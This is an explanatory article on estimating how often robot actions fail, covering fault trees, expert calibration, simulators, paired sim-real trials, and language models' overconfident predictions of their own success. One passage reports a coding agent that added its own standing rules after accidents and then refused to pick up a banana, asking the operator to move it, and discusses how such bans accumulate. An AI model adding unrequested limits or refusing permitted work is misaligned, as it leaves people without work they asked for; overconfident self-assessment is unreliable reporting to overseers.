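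A ban on using a wet gripper still implies that drying it prevents enough failures to be worth the time. Suppose drying takes 20 seconds and cleaning up a broken cup takes ten minutes. Drying is then worthwhile only if it lowers the failure probability by more than 20/600, or 3.3 percentage points. In the invented figures for the kitchen robot, drying lowers it by 45 points at the rim and 4 points at the handle, so the ban is right for both grips, though only just for the handle. If the cup is plastic and dealing with a drop takes one minute, the threshold rises to 33 points, and the ban wastes time whenever the robot uses the handle. An engineer can therefore write a good ban without knowing the probabilities, as long as the benefit is clearly above or below the threshold.

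### Building a number from parts

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a team lists the ways each part or step can fail and the consequences of each failure. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. A cup that slips and breaks might score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, and a gripper that closes on empty air might score 3 × 6 × 5 = 90. These products can't be used as probabilities, because a frequency score of 6 doesn't mean "three times as often as 2". The list of failures is more useful to someone designing a planner, because it shows what the robot should log.

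A *fault tree* does produce a probability. It starts from an unwanted event and works back to the causes. Suppose a cup lift fails if the gripper has a fault, which happens in 1% of lifts, or if the vision system has one, which happens in 2%. If the faults are independent, the lift fails with probability

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

Independence hardly matters here, because the answer would be 3% if the two faults never coincided and 2% if every gripper fault coincided with a vision fault. Independence matters much more when a failure requires several things to go wrong together, as with the two separately written programs described earlier.

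The tree also leaves out any cause that nobody thought of. The calculation above, for example, omits a greasy handle. Adding a cause can only raise the total, so an incomplete tree gives too low a figure if its other numbers are right.

The 1% and the 2% also need a source. A manufacturer may have tested the gripper through a million cycles, and then the tree uses failures that somebody else recorded. This helps because parts often have much longer records than the robots built from them. If the figures are guesses, the tree combines them consistently but doesn't make them more accurate.

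Estimates of how likely a complicated machine is to fail can differ by a factor of a thousand. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost a shuttle on two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

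### How accurate are experts?

*Learning from Experts* (2008) explains that the calibration check described earlier also applies to experts. Checking an engineer's estimate that 2% of lifts fail takes hundreds of lifts, so calibration is hard to test for rare failures, which are the ones people most want an expert's opinion on.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes Roger Cooke's *Classical Model*, a well-known way to test experts and combine their answers. Experts first answer "seed" questions to which the organisers know the answers, giving ranges instead of single numbers. One score, calibration, measures how well the ranges match the true answers, and another is higher for narrower ranges. The two scores determine each expert's weight, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

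Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions but not on general knowledge. In a comparison across 45 cases, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 and gave the best result of three methods in 27. However, the comparison was based on Cooke's own formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. This favours his method and doesn't show how well the weights work on new questions. The 2020 comparison cites studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

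Experts' scores can also mislead when the seed questions are related. If ten of twenty questions concern glazed mugs, an expert who misjudges how slippery glaze is may get all ten wrong for that one reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts and found that the usual score penalises well-calibrated experts when the answers depend on each other. Optimisation also gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts. The excessive penalty slightly improved the combined forecasts in these simulations, so a flawed test of experts can still produce useful weights.

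For a robot, good seed questions would be about actions whose failure rates somebody has already recorded. Cooke's method therefore needs some recorded failure rates before it can be used to estimate the rates for new actions.

### Combining an expert's estimate with the record

The m-estimate described earlier can combine an expert's estimate with a robot's own runs. Suppose an engineer expects 2% of lifts to fail, and the team gives this opinion the weight of 50 runs. It then counts as one imaginary failure in 50 attempts. After 200 real runs with ten failures, the estimate is

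(1 + 10) / (50 + 200) = 4.4%

The record alone gives 5%. The answer depends on the weight, which few engineers could state directly. It is easier to ask for a limit that the engineer is 95% sure the failure rate won't exceed, and find the weight that matches it:

| Weight of the 2% estimate | Matching 95% limit | Estimate after 10 failures in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| 50 runs | 5.9% | 4.4% |
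| 200 runs | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 runs | 2.8% | 2.5% |

An engineer who estimates a failure rate of 2.8% claims to know as much as could be learned from a thousand lifts. If that claim were justified, the chance of seeing ten or more failures in 200 runs would be only about 1.5%. If the estimate were given the weight of only 50 runs, the chance would be about 11%. Seeing that many failures after giving the estimate the larger weight suggests that the weight was too large, or that the robot is not the one the engineer had in mind.

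An expert's past estimates are a better guide than the expert's confidence to how much weight a new estimate deserves. They can also show that the estimate itself needs correcting. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes a *calibration coefficient*, which is 1 for an expert whose forecast we would adopt unchanged and below 1 for an overconfident one. Suppose similar lifts fail 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the engineer estimates 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. A coefficient of 0.5 takes us halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, to odds of 1 to 21, or a failure probability of 4.5%.

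The weight should also be smaller if the expert's experience comes from different conditions. A thousand lifts with last year's gripper may count as only 50 with the new one. The choice of weight matters most when the robot's own record contains few or no failures, as with the 300 successful lifts described earlier.

### Language models as experts

A language model can estimate in seconds how likely an action is to succeed, even if no robot has tried it. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the planner in RATs, a system that lets a robot practise on tasks it sets itself. The planner must state a probability of success and the step most likely to cause trouble. Its instructions include "do not anchor on 0.8", because predictions that always fall between 0.75 and 0.85 carry no information.

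The instructions then give typical success rates from the system's own experience. Overall, about 30–40% of tasks succeed. Picking up an object that the gripper handles reliably and placing it on an open surface succeeds 45–65% of the time. Tasks that involve opening and closing a drawer succeed 10–25% of the time, and tasks with objects that the gripper handles badly, such as butter or a wine bottle, succeed about 5% of the time. The planner starts from these rates and adjusts them to the scene in its camera image, so its estimates are partly based on recorded failures.

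Studies of software tasks suggest why the warning is necessary. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished work:

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
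|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seeing the finished work seemed to make the ranking slightly worse, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

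Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes, as can experts who trained at the same school. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Fitting a correction curve to its ordinary estimates reduced the error to 0.01, but this requires recorded outcomes. A planner also needs estimates that help it choose between tasks. A forecaster that gave every task a 35% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated on these tasks but useless for choosing between them. The corrected estimates have a ranking score of 0.58, so they can't be much better for this purpose.

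Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident before attempting programming tasks, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. They also offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models had a 50% chance of being able to do each task. After seeing their own results, some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, accepted fewer contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Even after failing half the time, all the models predicted success in more than half of the tasks. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the main weakness was in the estimates.

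*Blind Spots* (2026) tested newer models on tasks in a computer terminal. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of tasks, and by 15 to 41 on a harder one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's risk estimates within one field often err in the same direction, either too high or too low. This kind of error is fairly easy to correct once outcomes are available.

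None of these studies measured how well models predict whether a robot will drop a cup, but the models' errors were large enough to suggest giving their estimates little weight. Suppose a model gives an action a 23% chance of failure when the true rate is 78%, as in Gemini's average case. If that estimate counts as much as 50 runs, combining it with 200 real attempts that fail at the true rate gives a figure of only 67%.

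### Turning one accident into a rule

One failure can replace many if somebody can work out its cause. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, describe RAX, a system in which a coding agent writes and revises a robot's control programs. On real robots, the agent turned each of three accidents into a standing rule:

| Accident | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|
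| A mobile robot turned on the spot and pushed a cabinet with the rear of its base | Check every movement of the base against the floor area it will sweep |
| The same robot overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting | Stand up before lifting |
| A robot arm in an unusual posture hit a camera with its elbow | Use only natural postures and keep the arm away from the cameras |

The agent would have learned much less about the cabinet from counting collisions. One collision in 20 turns, for example, gives a Laplace estimate of 9% for any turn, whether in open space or beside furniture. The geometric check distinguishes these cases, and it also applies to tables and walls that the robot has never hit.

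The wrist rule has weaker support because the single overload could have been caused by the posture, the weight of the bucket or the speed of the lift. The human operator supplied the correction, so this rule relies on expert judgement as well as on the accident. Huang and colleagues report these cases as examples and don't establish how much the rules lowered the accident rate.

The rules also made the robot more cautious. When somebody placed a banana in front of the camera the arm had hit earlier, the agent refused to pick up the banana because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera. It asked the operator to move the banana instead.

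### When a rule blocks its own correction

The main objection to rules that forbid an action is that they also block the evidence that could correct them. If a new rubber coating makes wet lifts safe, a robot that never lifts with a wet gripper will collect no data showing this. Avoiding an action generally limits the data about it, and a rule can prolong this for as long as it stays in force.

RATs has a rule of this kind for its own skills. By default, it hides a skill from the planner once the skill has been used at least ten times and has succeeded in 20% or fewer of those uses. A skill with a true success rate of 40% has a 17% chance of succeeding two or fewer times in its first ten uses, so the rule will hide some useful skills because of bad luck.

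A mistaken ban may do very little harm. Moving a banana takes a few seconds, whereas a bumped camera needs recalibration, and in the same session the agent had to stop using another camera because it had moved too far to correct. But small burdens add up as rules accumulate. After 50 rounds of practice, RATs had stored 121 lessons and only 70 failed episodes, so some of the lessons probably rest on very little evidence.

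A rule about the cause of a failure blocks fewer actions than a rule about the action itself. "Never turn beside a cabinet" would block every such turn, while the check on the area the base sweeps as it turns allows any turn that has room. People can also test this check without a collision, by measuring the base and watching it turn on an empty floor.

A system can also track how well each rule works. RATs records how many times the planner has applied each lesson, how often the lesson helped and when it last helped. The planner is instructed to rely on a lesson that fits the task if it has been used at least twice and helped at least half the time, or if it helped recently. It should treat old or unreliable lessons as background. This lets bad advice lose influence over time. It works less well for bans, because a run that obeys an unnecessary ban may succeed and make the ban look helpful.

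Another response is to replace the ban with a penalty. The robot will then lift with a wet gripper when the alternatives are worse, and each lift adds an outcome to the record. The penalty has to be moderate, because a near-infinite one, like PELA's for dead ends, works almost like a ban.

People can also suspend a rule where failure does little harm. Suppose wet lifts are acceptable if they fail less than 10% of the time. If the robot lifted wet plastic cups over a folded towel 29 times without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be just below 10%. The result would apply to glass only if wet glass is no harder to grip than wet plastic.

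## Can simulated failures replace real ones?

A robot can fail in a simulator as often as needed without breaking anything, so it can run there without a guard. This lets simulation supply failures that prevention keeps out of real records. The simulated failure rate applies to the real robot only if the simulator includes the real causes of failure and makes them as strong and as frequent as they are in reality, and checking this takes real trials.

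### Counting failures in a simulator

A program can estimate a failure rate by repeatedly drawing a situation at random, simulating the action in it, and recording whether the action fails. For the kitchen robot, the program might vary the cup's weight and position and whether the gripper is wet. If 500 of 10,000 simulated lifts fail, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%. A real robot that lifts 50 cups a day would need 200 days to collect as much data.

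This interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the choice of situations to simulate can affect the estimate far more. For example, when the robot lifts cups by the rim, its failure rate depends heavily on how often the gripper is wet. If the gripper is wet more often in the simulator than in reality, the estimated failure rate will be too high, even if the simulated physics is perfect.

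Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, apply sampling to whole plans. They define a plan's *robustness* as the probability that it reaches its goal when the starting conditions vary. They estimate this probability by running the plan from many sampled starting conditions and calculate an interval for it from the Beta distribution with a uniform prior.

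In their simplest example, a simulated car has to travel between 99 and 101 units of distance and almost stop. A slow plan takes 25 units of time and a fast one takes 17. The researchers varied the car's acceleration and drag around their expected values and ran 1,000 samples for each size of error:

| Largest error in acceleration and drag | Slow plan succeeds | Fast plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
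| 1% | 99–100% | 54–60% |
| 5% | 18–22% | 9–12% |
| 10% | 8–12% | 4–7% |

The slow plan is better in every row, so a planner could choose it without knowing how large the errors are. But its success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%, and more samples wouldn't narrow that range.

Real records can help choose which situations to simulate. Percassi and colleagues tested traffic-signal plans on 90 situations from weekday-morning data on a road corridor in Yorkshire, although a traffic model still produced the outcomes. They had no such data for a two-armed robot that turns the links of a jointed object, so they made up a distribution of measurement errors, which they state doesn't represent any physical system.

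### Trying out settings before acting

A robot can also use a simulator in the middle of a task, to choose settings for its next actions. Kazhoyan and Beetz call their version *plan projection*. It works as follows:

1. The robot finds an object with its cameras and copies what it believes about the room into a simulator.
2. It runs the fetching and delivering part of its plan four times there. For each run, it samples an arm, a type of grasp and places to stand. The simulated robot jumps between the key positions of each movement, so a run takes only about six seconds.
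3. A log shows which actions succeeded and with which settings. The robot discards the failed runs, and from the rest it keeps the settings that need the least movement.
4. The real robot looks at the object again, calculates new arm movements and carries out the plan with the chosen settings. If they fail, it uses its normal recovery routines.

In the 2018 tests, a PR2 robot brought milk, a cup, cereal, a bowl and a spoon to a breakfast table ten times with projection and ten times without. Projection reduced average reaching and collision failures per run from 55.45 to 9.82. The share of objects delivered rose from 91% to 96%, but that difference is only two or three objects in 50 and could be luck. Without projection, the robot usually succeeded eventually by driving to another spot and trying again, so projection mainly reduced failed attempts.

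The simulator's physics was simple, but it covered the failures that mattered in this test, most of which happened because the arm couldn't reach a position or would have hit the furniture. The simulator checked reach with the same software as the real robot and had a precise model of the furniture. It couldn't simulate an object slipping out of the gripper, so it would predict the same result for a wet gripper as for a dry one.

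Kazhoyan and Beetz acknowledge that projection assumes failures have the same distribution in the simulator as in reality. They planned to learn models of the missing failures from the robot's experience, which would again require a record that contains failures. Projection also doesn't produce a failure probability, because the robot tries each sampled combination of settings only once.

### Learning what makes a stack fall

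Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, used a simulator to learn why stacked cubes fall. Their program dropped a 5-centimetre cube onto another one 40,000 times, each time from a random height and with a random offset from the centre of up to 3 centimetres along each side. Because the program chose these values at random, a link between position and outcome can't come from a hidden common cause.

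The program then divided the heights and offsets into intervals and estimated the chance of success for each combination. The result is a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which variables affect which, with a table of probabilities. If the predicted chance of success is too low, the program searches for the closest combination with a high enough chance and moves the cube to that position before dropping it.

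In 40,000 new simulated drops, these corrections reduced the failure rate from 74% to 1.9%. For towers of three cubes on a base, a model trained on 800,000 simulated attempts reduced failures from 81% to 20%. A model of the first drop alone, applied to each cube in turn, reduced failures slightly more with a twentieth of the data. But the tower model could detect errors that build up from one drop to the next. In one example, every cube was 1 centimetre off in the same two directions. Each drop looked safe by itself, but the tower fell at the third cube.

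All these percentages come from a simulator that contained falling cubes and no robot. In earlier work, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro found that simulated and real stacks had the same outcome, success or failure, about 70% of the time, so we can't assume the 97% would hold on a real robot. The physical evidence in the 2022 paper is 12 trials on two examples, in which all six uncorrected towers fell and all six corrected ones stood.

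The 74% depends on the offsets the researchers chose to simulate, so it isn't any robot's failure rate either. For the towers, they chose a different distribution to get a more even mix of successes and failures. This is a good way to learn what makes cubes fall, but to estimate how often they fall, we also need to know how far off centre a real robot places them. A robot can measure this without dropping anything, since every successful placement also has an offset. The simulator would then only have to estimate the chance of a fall at each offset.

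How often failures occur also affects whether the corrections are worthwhile. The model for single cubes predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded, and the model for whole towers did so for 91%. These false alarms matter little if four towers in five would fall anyway. But a robot that rarely misplaces a cube would make most of its corrections to towers that were already safe.

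### Simulating rare conditions more often

Suppose one cup in 1,000 is slippery, and the robot drops 40% of slippery cups and no others. In 10,000 simulated lifts with the usual mix of cups, only about ten cups would be slippery and about four would fall. *Importance sampling* simulates the rare condition more often and then gives each of those runs less weight. With Y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from n runs is

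(1/n) × the sum of Y × w

w = real probability of the situation / simulated probability of the situation

If the program makes half of the 10,000 cups slippery, each slippery lift has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 slippery lifts fail and no other lifts do. The estimated failure rate is then 2,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Inverse probability weighting, described earlier for unguarded lifts, corrects a record in a similar way.

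The simulation estimates the failure rate for slippery cups more precisely than for ordinary ones. Each ordinary lift has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would raise the overall estimate from 0.04% to 0.06%. Even with no failures in 5,000 ordinary lifts, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is 0.06%, so the overall rate could be about 0.1%. A team that isn't sure ordinary cups are safe should simulate more of them.

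The figure of one slippery cup in 1,000 has to come from a record or an expert. If the true figure is one in 200, the failure rate is 0.2%, and no number of simulated lifts will reveal the mistake. The same difficulty affects driverless cars. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess driving software in simulation, but that the real mix of environments is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees.

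### The simulation gap

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how often an action fails in a simulator and how often it fails in reality. If the simulator leaves out a cause of failure, such as grease, the simulated rate is usually too low. Wrong physics or wrong frequencies can make it too low or too high.

A small error in a simulator's physics can have a large effect. Suppose a gripper presses on a 400-gram cup from two sides, with 5 newtons on each side. The cup stays in place if the friction coefficient, which measures how well the surfaces grip, is at least 0.39. If the simulator uses 0.5 for every cup, no simulated cup slips, even if a real wet cup has a coefficient of 0.3 and slips every time.

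Researchers often check a simulator by comparing its results with real ones across several policies or tasks. *DreamFAR* (2026) describes a simulator tested on putting plates into a bin, throwing bottles into a bin and folding a T-shirt. For each of six combinations of policy and task, the team ran 32 attempts on the real robot and 32 in the simulator. The correlation between average real and simulated progress was 0.71 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). With only six points, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would appear about 11% of the time even if real and simulated progress were unrelated. The simulator also tended to show more progress than the real robot made.

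*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.983, between the predicted and real success rates of six policies. Its simulator, HF-WM, takes a starting image and a sequence of robot actions and generates video of the predicted result. The team evaluated each policy on the same 90 sessions, and GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded.

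Even a perfect correlation with real failure rates doesn't mean that simulated failure rates are right. If three grips really fail 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and a simulator gives 5%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is exactly 1 and the grips are ranked correctly, but every simulated rate is half the real one.

### Correcting the rate with paired trials

A team can measure the gap by running the same scenes in the simulator and in reality. The corrected failure rate is

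average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

with a failure counted as 1 and a success as 0. The first average comes from a large number of simulated runs, and the second from the paired scenes.

Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated lifts fail. The team also runs 100 other scenes both in simulation and in reality, and counts five simulated failures and nine real ones. The simulator undercounted failures by four per 100 scenes, so the corrected rate is 4% + 4% = 8%.

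How certain this is depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenes as the real robot:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, all 5 simulated failures also happen in reality | 8% | ±3.9 points |
| Paired, 3 of the 5 also happen in reality | 8% | ±5.5 points |
| Paired, none of the 5 happens in reality | 8% | ±7.3 points |
| The 100 real trials alone | 9% | ±5.6 points |

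A simulator makes the estimate more precise if it tends to fail in the scenes where real runs fail. Otherwise, the estimate can be less precise than it would be without a simulator. In every case, the margin depends largely on the 100 paired scenes. Raising the number of simulated runs from 10,000 to a million would reduce the first margin by less than a tenth of a point.

SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, uses this correction and adds an interval that is valid for any number of trials. The scenes must be independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work, and the team must choose at random which of them to run on the real robot. If the team picks only easy scenes, the correction will be too small.

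Using a physics simulator and two kinds of robot policy, the researchers found that SureSim needed 20–25% fewer real trials to reach similarly tight bounds. A team that would have run 100 real trials would still need 75 to 80. The researchers also describe a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

The savings are modest because they depend on how closely simulated and real outcomes match in each scene. Even with unlimited simulated runs and the best possible weighting, this kind of correction reduces the number of real trials needed by about the square of the scene-by-scene correlation between simulated and real outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the trials. The high correlations reported across policies don't guarantee a high correlation across scenes, because a simulator can correctly predict that a robot will fail in ten scenes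 out of 100 but pick the wrong ten.

Paired trials also help little with rare failures. If an action fails once in 1,000 real attempts, 100 paired trials have a 90% chance of including no real failure. The team then can't tell whether the simulator's rare failures are realistic, and the upper limit on the failure rate from the real trials is still 3%.

Choosing real trials more carefully can also reduce how many are needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model to pick which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test next, within a limit of 100 real trials. The paper still treats real trials as the standard for judging simulators, because simulators still differ from the real world in appearance and physics.

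### Practising on a rebuilt failure

Some recent systems start from a real failure and use simulation to produce many variants of it. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that predict how an action will change the relations between objects, such as whether one object is on top of another. If the observed relations differ from the predicted ones, the robot records a failure. It then rebuilds the scene in a simulator from simple shapes and repeats the action there.

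If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the robot's prediction was wrong. Fail2Progress then creates 20 new scenes that preserve the relations that held before the failure but change the objects' positions. It also picks actions whose predicted results are uncertain. It uses *Stein variational inference*, which adjusts a set of candidate scenes at once and keeps them different from one another. The robot's prediction model then trains on the results.

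In a simulated task of organising a table, success rose from 11% to 86% over 300 trials per method. The success rate was 16% with 2,000 added training examples that didn't target the failure, and 24% when the robot could replan after failures. On a real robot, it was about 80%, with ten trials for each number of objects.

If the simulated result doesn't match the real one, Fail2Progress attributes the failure to the gap between simulation and reality and doesn't try to correct it. Its simulator presets friction for each type of object, so a greasy mug would behave like a clean one, and the robot would learn nothing from dropping it. These unmatched failures are the best evidence of what the simulator lacks, so a team could use them to improve it, or at least report what share of real failures it can reproduce. Huang and colleagues also note that performance fell when they added noise to the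 robot's measurements, and that the system doesn't account for worn hardware or people disturbing the scene.

In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put more effort into making the rebuilt scene realistic. A vision-language model analyzes video of a failed run to identify the earliest visible mistake and its likely cause. Their system builds a detailed model of the workspace from a smartphone video and models of the objects from pictures taken by the robot's wrist camera. It then varies the conditions related to the failure, such as the position of a drawer, and leaves the others unchanged.

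A program adapts earlier successful demonstrations to the new scenes and keeps those that work in the simulator. The robot first learns from these and its original real demonstrations, then practises in the simulator by trial and error.

The researchers tested four tasks on a real robot arm: picking fruit, placing a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. They ran 20 trials of each task under the original conditions and 20 under conditions that had caused failures:

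| Training | Success, original conditions | Success, failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of new human demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation with broad random variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% |

This is good evidence that a rebuilt failure can teach a robot to avoid similar ones. Most of the improvement came from the adapted demonstrations, which alone raised success under the failure conditions to 83.75%. Trial and error without them reached only 32.5%, because the robot rarely succeeded by chance and so had little to learn from.

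The evidence for using F4R's simulator to estimate failure rates is weaker. Across 24 versions of the policy, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.76, and Yu and colleagues warn that simulated success isn't an exact estimate of real performance. F4R's diagnosis was right on the first attempt in 69 of 80 runs. The six cases unresolved after a second attempt involved small camera shifts or changes in lighting, so F4R may miss some causes more often than others.

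Both systems can rebuild a failure only after it has happened. They also choose scenes for their resemblance to a failure, so the share of failures in those scenes isn't the robot's usual failure rate. The 80 real trials of F4R under failure conditions give a failure rate for those conditions, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%. To estimate the robot's usual failure rate, a planner would also need to know how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

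### What a protected robot's record can check

Simulation solves part of the conflict between preventing failures and learning from them. A simulated robot can keep trying a lift that went badly at first, and a team can switch off the robot's slip monitor without risk. The team can run the same scenes with and without the monitor to measure both failure rates. A real log can't provide both if the monitor is always on.

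The log can still help check the simulator. In the earlier example, the monitor stepped in on 150 of 1,000 lifts, and ten lifts failed anyway. A simulator that produces very different numbers with its monitor on must be wrong. But two simulators could both match the log and still give different estimates of how many of those 150 lifts would have failed without the monitor. Running real lifts without the monitor could settle the question.

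Teams can avoid some of these trials by checking parts of the simulator separately. They can measure the friction of a wet glass without dropping it, and compare simulated drops of plastic cups with real ones. These checks make the simulator more credible, but they don't reveal causes of failure that nobody thought to include. A simulator is especially valuable for a lift that could injure someone, but checking it against real failures is also especially hard.

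Once a team has checked a simulator against real trials, it can use the simulator to compare many plans without running new real trials for each one. But if a planner picks the best of 1,000 simulated plans, it will tend to pick one whose chance of success the simulator overestimates, just as a grasp with a perfect record is probably less reliable than its record suggests. Paired trials of other plans may not reveal this error, so the team should also test the chosen plan on the real robot.
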